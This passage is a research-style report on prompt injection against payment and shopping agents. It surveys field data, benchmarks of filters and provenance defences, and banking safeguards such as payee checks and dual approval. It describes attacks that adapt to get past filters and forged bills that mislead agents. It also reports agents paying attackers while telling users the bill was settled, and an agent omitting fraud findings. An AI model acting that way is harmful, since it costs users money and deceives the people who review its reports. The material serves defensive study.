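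Cryptocurrency transfers are public, so Zscaler could check the author's wallet. It had received money, but in larger sums than the page charged, and Zscaler suggests the author may have used it in earlier attacks. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* likewise reports that no payment matched the requested amount. The check could not cover card payments, which outsiders can't see. Even a matching payment could have come from a hurried programmer rather than an AI agent, because the page also showed the fee to human visitors.

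Zscaler then built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool and ran it on the fake site with 26 models, using no real money and setting no spending limit. Four models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models. This is still a laboratory result, although Zscaler calls it "measurable real-world impact". Unlike in most experiments, though, a real attacker wrote the text. Zscaler reports which models paid but not the number of attempts, so four out of 26 is not an attack success rate.

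A second fake site in Zscaler's report impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to convince AI models that it was genuine. When the models could also see the real DeBank site, none of the 26 accepted the fake. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and another accepted it when it appeared alone. A company that pays invoices could make a similar comparison if it keeps its own verified list of suppliers' accounts.

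An OECD account of Zscaler's findings goes beyond what Zscaler reported. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents. According to its summary, which is labelled "AI generated", agents made unauthorised payments and users lost money. In Zscaler's own report, agents made payments only in the sandbox. A count of losses based on the monitor would therefore include one that nobody has shown to have occurred.

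### How common injected text is on the web

Ten or eleven pages give little indication of how often an agent will encounter such text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) tried to count it by searching the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injected text. The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

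Text that matches a phrase may be an attack or an article about attacks, so two reviewers checked the matches, handling near-identical ones as a group. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches. Google had the same problem in its own scan, where many matches came from research papers and educational blog posts.

The confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Khodayari and colleagues added examples from two search services that index internet servers, which brought the total to 15,387. They then sorted the examples by purpose, and some had more than one.

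| Apparent purpose of the text | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the model's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

Payments are not among the study's categories. Forcepoint and Zscaler found pages with payment instructions, but such instructions were probably either rare on the public web in late 2025 or worded in ways the search missed. Much of what the study found was defensive text from site owners who did not want AI systems to use their content.

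Site operators put 80.6% of the Common Crawl instances on their own pages. Outsiders wrote the rest, mainly in material such as job postings, with 1.8% in comments and similar posts. An attack through a payment reference is more like one in a comment, because a stranger is writing in someone else's system.

Banking sites had comparatively low rates of injected text, but this is weak evidence that bank customers are safe. The archive holds public pages, and payment references are behind a login, so the study could have missed any number of references containing injected text. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for the public web too, because they searched for known English phrases and could not detect text that a site shows only to AI agents.

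The researchers also tested whether the text worked by giving 100 of the examples to 13 models in four formats and asking for a summary of each page. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the model received only a page's plain text and 1.1% when it received the page's full code, which contains clues that the text was not meant for human readers. Part of that gap is due to errors, which ended a fifth of the full-code runs because the code was too long for some models.

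The plain-text result is more relevant to payments because a payment reference has no page around it, so a model has fewer clues about it unless the developer adds labels. But summarising a web page is very different from paying a bill, and most of the text in the sample was crude. It was not written for financial gain or tailored to the user's request.

The number of attacks seems to be growing. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google found 32% more malicious instances in February 2026 than in November 2025. *Fooling AI Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, also describes cases on live websites, though neither it nor Google's scan estimated what share of the web is affected. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's researchers as saying they had not seen significant amounts of advanced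 attacks, which they took as a sign that attackers were not yet using published research on a large scale. That was in the spring, and agents that can pay have become more common since.

### Payment text used against people

People have used payment references to send abusive messages without any AI being involved. In 2020 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that, within three months, more than 8,000 of its customers had received several small deposits with potentially abusive messages, many for less than one Australian dollar. Some senders were former partners whom the recipients had blocked on the phone and on social media but could not block from making bank transfers.

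The bank began to block payments with abusive wording made through its app or website. A list of forbidden words misses threats made in polite language, so the bank also trained a model to look for patterns of abuse. By 2023 that model was finding about 1,500 high-risk cases a year. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, published a guide in 2021 to help other banks detect the same misuse.

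The bank started looking only after staff noticed disturbing messages in one customer's account, although it already held the text of all those payments. A bank today could likewise hold injected text without noticing it, because such text is less conspicuous than a threat and may not upset anyone who reads it.

Fraudsters have used invoices in a similar way. *PayPal Phishing Scam Uses Invoices Sent Via PayPal* (2022), by the security journalist Brian Krebs, describes criminals who sent real invoices through PayPal with a false warning and a phone number in the note to the customer. The emails came from PayPal's servers, so they passed the checks that catch forged senders, and the link led to a genuine PayPal page. A customer who rang the number reached the criminals, who tried to take control of the customer's computer.

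The false login request at bunq also impersonated a trusted company, but through an assistant instead of an email. These older cases make it plausible that criminals would try injected text if it were profitable, but they don't show that it is. An abusive former partner usually doesn't mind the recipient knowing who they are, whereas a thief who sends a bank transfer leaves an account number behind.

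### Outside agents in customers' accounts

An attack of this kind works only if a model reads the text, and banks no longer control which models do. In *Scoop*, an October report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that major US banks were detecting other companies' AI agents inside customer accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions from the customer.

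Mills relied on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". That statement does not rule out agents that customers had given access themselves. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* covered the story the next day but drew on Mills's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

Mills's report is relevant because an agent with a customer's login can open the list of transactions and read the reference on each one. If the landlord gives his password to such an agent, none of the protections around his bank's own assistant apply. The bank can't hide the references from the agent without also hiding them from the landlord, and it can't check the agent's answers. Mills doesn't mention injected text or stolen money.

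Many banks also can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. To a bank, an agent that followed an injected instruction would look the same as one that acted on its own, made a mistake, or carried out a request the bank didn't know about. The unexplained actions in Mills's report are therefore compatible with prompt injection but are not evidence of it.

Mills's sources said that Morgan Stanley had responded by starting to block agents, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Most banks have allowed agents read-only access, which they already give budgeting apps, or are moving towards it. Read-only access would prevent an agent from sending payments through the connection, but not from misleading the customer or leaking account details.

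### The six banks' warning on shopping agents

A month earlier, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, New Zealand's ASB Bank and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had published a report on agents that shop for their users. According to the Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story, the banks' main concern was that the technology is moving faster than industry standards and consumer protection. Customers feared that an agent would buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam, and did not know who would help them if that happened.

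The banks cited agents that ask for a customer's card details and type them into a website, or that steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protection. Either practice would make injected text more dangerous. For example, an agent that already holds the card number can pay a fake shop without the customer seeing a screen from the bank.

The banks have a stake in the matter because they compete with technology companies for control of the payment, but they also want shopping agents to succeed. They described risks, and the Reuters story includes no count of losses. Exposure is still small at some shops. John Lewis, a British retailer, said in September that 2.5% of searches came from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

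### Confirmed losses and why they could go unrecorded

None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost money because an AI followed text in a payment reference or an invoice. The tests on the two bank assistants moved no money either. The OECD's entry comes closest to a recorded loss, but it concerns web pages and involves no real payment.

Victims would easily notice some losses but might not learn what caused them. If the landlord's agent sent €4,000 to a thief, the heating firm would soon ask the landlord why he had not paid for his boiler. An investigator who found a false account number on the payment would probably record ordinary invoice fraud. A bank customer who entered a password after a false login request would appear in the statistics as a phishing victim. When an agent pays with the customer's own login, the bank's records may show only a payment by the customer.

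Somebody would have to know what the model had read to find the real cause. The bank has the payment and the reference, but if an outside agent was used, the customer or the company that runs the agent would hold any record of the context. There may be no such record. Ryt Bank, for example, discards the context after each session, which could make an attack harder to reconstruct. Running the request again may not help, because a model can answer differently the second time and its developer may have updated it.

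Small thefts are even less likely to be discovered. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within typical agents' spending limits. A customer who notices a $3 charge for a software licence may assume the agent needed it.

PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the six banks want every purchase by an agent to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for. Such a record would show when an agent had paid for something the customer had not requested. To distinguish an attack from a mistake, it would also need to include the text the agent retrieved between the request and the payment.

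## Format validation and text filters under test

A record of what an agent read can explain a bad payment, but only after the money has gone. Banks and software companies can also act earlier by checking the format of third-party text, letting less of it reach the model, or running a text filter, which is software that tries to detect or remove injected instructions before the model reads them.

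How well these measures work depends heavily on the attacker. In one test with a simulated bank, a filter stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Attacks tailored to the filter succeeded in more than half of the same cases.

### What format validation was built to do

Format validation means checking a field's length, characters and structure before accepting it. The UK Department for Education's security standard *Processing User Input (input validation and sanitisation)* tells software developers to accept only input that looks exactly as expected and to reject or drop everything else. In payments, format validation keeps messages readable at every bank that handles them.

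MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, explains that validation also helps stop software from running hostile input as code or as a command.

MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, suggests defining valid input as a formal language, meaning a set of strings with exact rules for membership. A program called a recogniser then accepts only strings that follow the rules. This works well for dates, since a program can reliably tell whether "2026-03-01" is one. But nobody has such rules for separating harmless English sentences from harmful ones. A recogniser for SEPA payment references can check that the text has at most 140 permitted characters, but it would accept both "Rent March" and an instruction to the landlord's AI assistant if they met that requirement.

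GitHub's *Validate all the things* (2022) recommends validation as probably the best single habit for making software more secure, but calls it only a secondary defence. Language models have no main defence comparable to parameterised queries.

Validation does narrow the channel, because it leaves an attacker only the fields that accept ordinary words. The stronger measures concentrate on those.

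### Fixed answers instead of free text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that divides the work between two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't take any action. The agent that can act never sees the text. It receives only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance.

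In the shopping test, the quarantined model turned each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The agent saw only the median scores and the number of reviews. This reduced the rate at which injected text in a review misled the agent from 31.7% to zero, and the agent bought the right product about as often as before.

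A calendar agent did equally well, with the attack success rate falling from 63% to zero. For an agent that fixed software bugs, the attack success rate fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs it fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45%, probably because the explanations in bug reports don't fit into numbers and lists.

None of these tests involved payments, but this design would suit the landlord's question about the March rent. The quarantined model could read each payment reference and report whether it concerns rent. *L3M* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for bug reports, in which the only allowed answers are "yes", "no" and "unclear". Ordinary software converts any other reply into "unclear". An attacker who takes over the quarantined model can therefore change only which of the three words the agent receives.

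A wrong word can still do harm if, for instance, a stranger gets his one-cent transfer classified as rent. But the agent would have the true amount from the bank's records and could see that one cent doesn't cover a month's rent. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception, so the zeros they report apply only to injected instructions.

### Withholding text the task does not need

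An agent that needs one email address may retrieve a whole contact record, including a description and comments. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, tested a way to discard the rest. Before each tool call, a model specifies the expected data, its format and plausible values, then extracts only that data from the result. When the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise, a second step checks whether the text would trigger a tool call and removes the parts responsible.

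With both checks in place, the most effective of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded at most 0.53% of the time against three open models, compared with 22% to 30% without the checks. But even without an attack, the checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-32B completed from 83.5% to 45.4%, and the other two models also completed substantially fewer tasks.

Yu and colleagues name an important limitation for payments. If the retrieved data contains a false address for the payee, their method passes it on, because an address is what the agent asked for.

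*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that hides outsiders' text on web pages by default. An agent that needs some of that text can ask a quarantined model, which returns structured answers. In one version, the quarantined model may also return free text if the user approves the extract first. This allows the agent to do more tasks, but a bank customer would have to judge whether a stranger's words were safe for the agent to read.

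A bank can avoid that judgement by programming its search tool to leave out the payment reference, which also means no model has to read it.

A filter can also withhold data from what the agent sends out. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested software that removes unnecessary private data from an agent's tool calls. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 57.7% to 18.2%, mainly by preventing leaks. It also removed some data that the agent needed, and the share of tasks completed fell from 83% to 70%.

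### A filter that worked until attackers adapted

The same study had a better result with a filter on incoming data, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues call a firewall. A language model read every tool result alongside the user's request and rewrote the result without any suspected instructions. The attack success rate fell from 57.7% to zero, while the share of tasks completed fell from 83% to 74%.

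They looked into nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the filter. In seven, the filter had kept the necessary information and the agent made a mistake. In the other two, the filter had removed something the task required. (They also report that the filter never mistook harmless text for an attack, which is hard to reconcile with those two cases.)

The filter did not keep the attack success rate at zero against stronger attacks. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a series of these attacks, including some that adapted to the filter, raised the rate to 30%. The same series reached 75.5% against PromptArmor, another filter based on a language model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not run this series on the banking tasks.

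They also found faults in the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo cases, the injected text replaced the items and amounts on the bill that the user wanted to pay, so no agent could have paid it correctly, even one that ignored the attack. This makes attacks appear to disrupt ordinary work more than they do, though it doesn't affect whether the attacker got paid.

### Ten defences in a simulated bank

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks, using AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks and five main models. The adaptive attacker did not know which defence was in place and learned only how often each attempt succeeded.

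This is a realistic amount of feedback for payment fraud, because a thief can see whether money arrives in his account. An attacker who only wanted to mislead the landlord would get much less feedback.

PIGuard, a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection, stopped all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 28% of cases across the three environments and in 56.3% of the banking cases. The table gives the banking results for GPT-4o mini, with each percentage based on 144 attack cases. The last column shows how many of the 16 ordinary requests the agent completed when not under attack.

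| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adapting attacks | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.9% | 67.4% | 9 |
| Reminder | Puts a warning before retrieved data | 50.7% | 54.2% | 9 |
| Spotlighting | Marks where retrieved data begins and ends | 61.8% | 56.9% | 8 |
| PromptGuard | Removes sentences that a classifier flags | 63.9% | 61.1% | 9 |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that a classifier flags | 0% | 56.3% | 9 |
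| ProtectAI | Removes sentences that a classifier flags | 5.6% | 22.2% | 8 |
| DataFilter | A language model rewrites the data | 22.2% | 40.3% | 9 |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls to a policy based on the request | 8.3% | 10.4% | 8 |
| DRIFT | Compares each action with a plan based on the request | 4.9% | 10.4% | 8 |
| CaMeL | Checks where the values in a tool call came from | 0% | 0% | 7 |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that came from untrusted data | 0% | 0% | 8 |

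The adaptive attacks had to use new text, so they sometimes did worse than the fixed ones. A real attacker could use either, which makes the higher percentage the better guide.

Warnings and markers barely helped. The four filters varied widely, and their results against fixed attacks were poor predictors of their results against adaptive ones. PIGuard did better than ProtectAI against fixed attacks but much worse against adaptive ones. A bank that chose a filter by its score on a standard benchmark could easily have picked the wrong one.

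The last four defences restrict what the agent does instead of looking for suspicious wording, and they held up better. ROPE's result calls for some caution because four of its five authors also wrote *AutoDojo*. But two of those four also helped create PIGuard, and they reported that it failed.

Newer models were harder to attack. With PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 6.3% of the banking cases against GPT-5.4 mini and 0.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The models themselves account for part of this resistance, since Haiku's rate was only 2.1% with no defence. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a more capable model, the rate with PIGuard was zero for fixed attacks and 13.2% for adaptive ones.

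### The cost in completed tasks

With GPT-4o mini, the filters made little difference to how many of the simulated bank's 16 requests were completed, since a difference of one request could be chance. The losses were larger in the travel environment, where PIGuard reduced the model's completed tasks from 65% to 25%. Across all three environments, PIGuard reduced completed tasks from 66.7% to 43.9%. Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to filters removing harmless text that the agent needs.

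A more capable agent completes more requests without a defence, so it can lose more when one is added. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 15 of the 16 banking requests with no defence, 16 with PIGuard, 13 with ROPE, 8 with ProtectAI and 6 with CaMeL. A bank therefore has to measure the loss with its own model and its own customers' requests, because neither a benchmark average nor another model's result predicts it well.

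### How much the user leaves to the document

Ma and colleagues also sorted the requests by how much outside content determines what the agent does. A user who dictates a new address leaves nothing important to outside content. A user who asks the agent to pay a bill specifies the action, but the payee and amount come from the document. When a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, even the action comes from the list.

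The table shows the success rates of adapting attacks on GPT-4o mini across the three environments.

| What the user leaves to outside content | No defence | PIGuard | ProtectAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the action nor its details | 32.3% | 17.3% | 3.9% |
| Details such as the payee or amount | 60.5% | 31.1% | 18.5% |
| The action itself | 79.2% | 54.2% | 45.8% |

The bottom row covers only 24 attack cases, built from four requests. Only one of those requests is from the banking environment, and in it the user tells the agent to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions in them. The middle row covers 238 cases and is more relevant to a bank, since 11 of the 16 banking requests are of the kind in that row.

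A bank could therefore reduce risk without changing the filter. The agent could refuse requests to follow whatever instructions a document contains, and require the customer to name the action. Most customers would lose little, but making them type in every payee and amount as well would defeat much of the purpose of an agent that pays bills.

### A bill with nothing to filter out

Ma and colleagues describe one run in which a user asked GPT-4o mini to pay the December bill, which an attacker had tampered with. PIGuard removed nearly all of the standard attack, and the attack failed. The adapted version contained no sentence that read as an explicit instruction, and PIGuard passed it on unchanged. The agent paid the attacker, then told the user that the bill was settled.

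The filter had no injected instruction to find because the user had already told the agent to pay. A user who says "pay this bill" is asking the agent to take the payee, amount and account number from the document. A thief only has to falsify one of those details, such as the account number on a forged bill for the landlord's boiler.

Researchers disagree about whether to call a forged bill like this one prompt injection. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from their definition because it doesn't change the agent's task. Ma and colleagues include cases where the agent makes the kind of payment the user requested but with details chosen by the attacker. The landlord loses €4,000 under either definition, but the distinction matters to a company deciding what to buy, because a filter that detects every instruction would still pass the forged bill. Catching it requires other evidence,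 such as the account number the heating firm gave when it registered as a supplier.

Developers could retrain a filter on the attacks that got past it. Ma and colleagues think this is worth doing, but point out that the attacker can then adapt to the retrained filter. A filter trained to block every new account number would also block genuine bills, such as those from suppliers that have sold their invoices.

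CaMeL and ROPE check where a value came from, so the attacker's wording makes no difference. ROPE, for example, blocks a payment if the account number comes from untrusted content rather than the user. But somebody still has to confirm the account number on a new supplier's first bill before the agent can pay.

### Showing the text as an image

Models learn to follow instructions mainly from written examples, while training usually presents images as something to describe. *Render Before Reading* uses this difference as a defence. Software turns all untrusted text into a picture of black letters on a white background for the model to read, while the user's request stays as text.

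The researchers tested this on part of AgentDojo's banking environment with a large pool of attacks. Automated methods produced some of them, and seven human experts spent 144 hours producing others. A case counted as a success for the attacker if any attack in the pool worked.

| Model | Attack success rate, text | Attack success rate, image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
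| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

Haiku improved greatly, but Gemini hardly improved at all. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were the most resistant to begin with, also improved little.

Attacks on undefended Haiku succeeded in 97.6% of cases here, compared with 2.1% of banking cases for the adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo*. The two tests used different cases, and this one counted a success if any attack from a large pool worked. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a low rate may reflect modest effort by the attacker.

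The protection also weakened when the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions shown as images. The success rate of attacks in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers may unintentionally cause the same effect when they train models to operate a computer from images of its screen.

Turning text into images as a defence has two more practical problems for payments. A model can misread strings that must be exact, such as account numbers, though a bank could avoid this by turning only the payer's words into an image and passing the account number separately as data. The defence also adds nothing for scanned invoices, because any injected text in them already reaches the model as an image.

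### What validation still contributes

Format validation makes the other measures easier to use. If strict rules cover the date, currency and amount, a bank has to withhold, filter or convert only the few remaining fields. Validation also catches most misread characters in an IBAN, which makes it less risky to read invoices as images.

Format validation may be most useful when applied to a model's answer instead of the third-party text it reads. The quarantined reader in *L3M* is safe to consult because ordinary software accepts only three specific words from it and treats everything else as "unclear". A bank's assistant could use the same check when it sorts payments into categories, so that only listed labels such as "rent" and "refund" get through, and never a sentence.

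## Payee verification, customer confirmation and dual authorisation

A forged boiler bill can pass every format check and contain nothing for a text filter to remove. Banks and companies faced forged bills long before AI assistants existed, and mostly guard against them without relying on the wording. They check who holds the account, ask the payer to approve the exact payment, phone the supplier, or have a second person review the payment.

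All these checks rely on the payer to do something, such as supply a name they know or look at the screen. An AI agent may now do this for them. Two industry leaders told a conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer, according to *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026).

### The name on the account

British banks used to deliver a transfer by sort code and account number and ignore the name. If a payer typed the heating firm's name with a thief's account number, the thief got the money. Confirmation of Payee, the UK's form of payee verification, has the customer's bank check the name against the account before he approves a payment. The result is a match, a close match or no match, according to *APP Fraud Reimbursement*, a page from obconnect, which sells such checks. If the name doesn't match,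 the customer sees a warning but can still go ahead.

Confirmation of Payee covers more than 99% of Faster Payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. *Pay.UK publishes 2025 annual report* records that banks were making over 2.7 million checks a day by the end of 2025. The rule requiring the service is binding, and Credit Connect's *Bank of Ireland fined £3.7m after missing Confirmation of Payee safeguard deadline* reports that the bank was 14 months late, which left more than 1.14 million new payees unprotected.

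The EU equivalent is Verification of Payee. The EU's 2024 instant payments regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer it free since October 2025, for both ordinary and instant euro transfers. The bank tells the payer the correct name if the one entered is nearly right, and warns that the money may go to somebody else if it is wrong. Businesses that submit payments in batches may opt out, and they are among the customers most likely to let software prepare their payments.

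### What happened to fraud against human payers

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) divides scams in which the victim authorises the payment into two groups. In the first, the victim means to pay a genuine recipient, but a criminal redirects the money, as with a forged boiler bill. In the second, the money reaches the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster, such as an online seller who never sends the goods. The group totals and averages below are calculated from UK Finance's figures.

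| Type of scam | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate scams, losses | £68.8m | £41.3m |
| Invoice and mandate scams, cases | 4,721 | 2,305 |
| Invoice and mandate scams, average loss | £14,600 | £17,900 |
| All scams that redirect a payment, losses | £220m | £139m |
| All scams by the intended payee, losses | £200m | £437m |

One would expect this pattern if name checks worked. They can expose a redirected payment, but they do little to stop a fraudster who gives their real name. UK Finance makes the same distinction.

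The figures are still weak evidence for the name check itself, because banks also improved their warnings and fraud detection in those years. Since October 2024 banks have also had to reimburse many victims, and the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* estimates that this policy reduces losses by £73 million a year. The study behind that estimate doesn't isolate the effect of name checks either, because Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* appears to list Confirmation of Payee as out of scope. According to Vixio, the regulator found in 2021 that the service had reduced accidental misdirection and prevented an even larger rise in scams.

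The EU's rule is little more than a year old, so no comparable run of figures exists for it.

### When the agent supplies the name

The landlord knows which firm fitted his boiler, so if he types that firm's name, a thief's account won't match it. An agent told to pay the attached bill may instead copy both the name and the account number from the bill, and if both belong to the thief, the bank will report a match.

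Payee verification confirms who holds an account, but not whether the customer wants to pay that person. An account in Alice's name would have passed this check in the GreyZone run where the assistant chose Alice instead of Contoso and then asked for confirmation.

The check becomes useful again if the name comes from a source the bill can't influence, such as the landlord's own request or a supplier record that predates the bill. The customer also has to see the result. If "no match" goes only to the agent, it is just more text in the agent's context, and a misled agent may pay anyway or downplay the warning. Ordinary software can hold the payment until the customer has seen the bank's own warning.

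### Codes tied to an amount and a payee

The EU's payment services directive also requires the authentication of an online payment to be tied to one amount and one payee. Under a 2018 regulation that sets out the details, the payer must be able to see the amount and payee while approving the payment. The resulting code is valid only for that combination, so the bank must reject it if either changes.

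This rule targets attackers who alter a payment between the customer's screen and the bank. Malicious software in a browser might display a €50 transfer to a friend while submitting €5,000 to a thief, but a code for the €50 transfer can't authorise the €5,000 one.

The UK kept these requirements when it left the EU. Losses from internet banking fraud there fell from £159.7 million in 2020 to £52.6 million in 2025. Some of that fall reflects customers switching to mobile apps, where losses rose from £21.6 million to £43.9 million. UK Finance also reports that criminals persuade card customers to reveal one-time passcodes, though it credits measures like these passcodes with reducing the average loss per case. These figures don't isolate the effect of tying a code to an amount and a payee.

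When an agent drafts the payment, the error can enter before the customer sees anything. If the draft contains the thief's account number, the landlord approves the draft with that number in it, and the code then ensures that the bank makes the payment he approved.

The approval screen is the customer's last chance to notice a mistake by the agent. It should come from the bank's own software, on a device the agent doesn't control, because a summary from the agent could repeat the mistake. Few people recognise an account number, so the screen would probably be more useful if it showed the account holder's verified name and whether the customer had paid that account before.

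EU banks may skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, within a cumulative limit, and for payments to recipients on a trusted list the customer has approved. An agent could therefore send a small payment to the wrong person without the customer seeing an approval screen. Adding a payee to the trusted list deserves as much care as a large payment, because later payments to that payee may not require authentication.

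### Calling the supplier back

In a typical invoice scam, a criminal gets into an email account, poses as a supplier and claims that its bank details have changed. Many companies check any such change by phoning the supplier on a number they already have. This call is usually a matter of company policy, unlike the name checks and codes that banks must provide.

Businesses have the most to gain from phone call-backs. In 2025 they bore 68% of UK losses from invoice and mandate scams, an average of about £23,000 per case. But these figures can't show how well call-backs work, because UK Finance counts only frauds that caused a loss and would not record a false account number that a phone call exposed.

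A call-back is useful because the phone number and the new bank details come from different places. An agent that updates supplier records from invoices can cause both to come from the same invoice. OpenPeppol's harmless sample of an invoice note gives a new phone number, which an agent might reasonably save. If a thief sent a note like this, the next call-back could go to the thief.

A company can avoid this by treating a new phone number as seriously as a new bank account and by not letting any agent that reads invoices change either. The employee who makes the call should take the number from the protected record, not from the agent's summary.

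### Two reviewers and one summary

Dual authorisation requires one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it. It is an old defence against mistakes, dishonest employees and pressure on a single person. It should also help against CEO fraud, in which a criminal impersonates a senior manager and demands an urgent transfer. UK Finance reported 197 UK cases in 2025, with an average loss of just over £28,000, but its figures don't separate companies that required a second approval from those that didn't.

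Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 10% of the bad payments that the first missed, so together they miss 1%. But if both rely on the same misleading summary, whatever fools one will probably fool the other, and together they may miss as many as 10%.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Bad payments approved out of 1,000 |
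|---|---|
| 10%, if the reviewers are independent | 10 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 100%, if the same summary always fools both | 100 |

Even the last row may be optimistic, because it assumes each reviewer still catches 90% of bad payments. Each would catch fewer if they relied on a summary that left out the evidence of fraud.

When an agent both prepares a payment and explains it to the approver, two people still sign off on the payment, but they rely on the same account of the facts. The approver can restore some independence by opening the invoice, purchase order and supplier record herself. Adding a second AI agent may help less than it seems, because two agents that run on the same model and read the same invoice may well make the same mistake. Approval also fails if the agent can reach the approver's channel, as PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) illustrates.

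### A fraud report with findings missing

A company could also use an AI agent as the reviewer. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and files for a particular kind of work. The user's request was always harmless, but the researchers had tampered with the skill or with files around it.

In one of the 155 cases, the agent had to compare invoices with a supplier list and purchase orders, then report any that looked fraudulent. Several invoices belonged in the report because their account numbers didn't match the supplier's. But the agent's reference files included a false note. When the attack worked, the agent relied on the note and left out one or more of the mismatches. The rest of the report looked normal, so a manager who read only the report would have had no reason to suspect an omission.

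This case is one of 25 in which an agent trusts misleading material. In that group, attacks succeeded 32% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code and 84% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash running in Gemini CLI. The average across all tested systems was 58.7%, the highest of the benchmark's six groups.

These rates don't apply directly to invoice text, because a supplier normally can't edit a company's reference files or the skills its agents use. The case still matters for dual authorisation because it shows how an AI reviewer can hide the evidence a human approver needs.

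Comparing account numbers with the supplier's record doesn't require a language model. Once the numbers have been extracted, ordinary software can list those that differ. An agent could be allowed to add comments to that list but not to delete entries.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

When an agent buys something, the shop and the payment company need evidence that the customer agreed to it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, provides that evidence with mandates, digitally signed records of what an agent may buy and pay for. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes the aim as keeping the items, prices and merchants consistent with what the customer explicitly approved.

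AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may make this purchase, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. The payment mandate includes a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the checkout. If someone attaches the mandate to a different purchase, the hash won't match.

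The customer can approve a purchase in two ways. In direct mode, he sees the final checkout and signs it. In autonomous mode, he signs limits in advance, and the agent later signs a purchase that has to fall within them. In both modes, the customer consents through a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software instead of a language model. This keeps the agent from rewording what the customer sees when he consents.

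AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol is therefore designed to limit what a hijacked agent can do. According to AP2's overview, the first version supports cards, and bank transfers are still on the roadmap.

### What a signature doesn't cover

Merchants write the product descriptions that a shopping agent reads before anyone signs the transaction. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested three attacks delivered through this text on the small Gemini models associated with AP2's sample agents.

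| Effect on the agent | Success rate | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up another user's payment methods | 90% | 50 |
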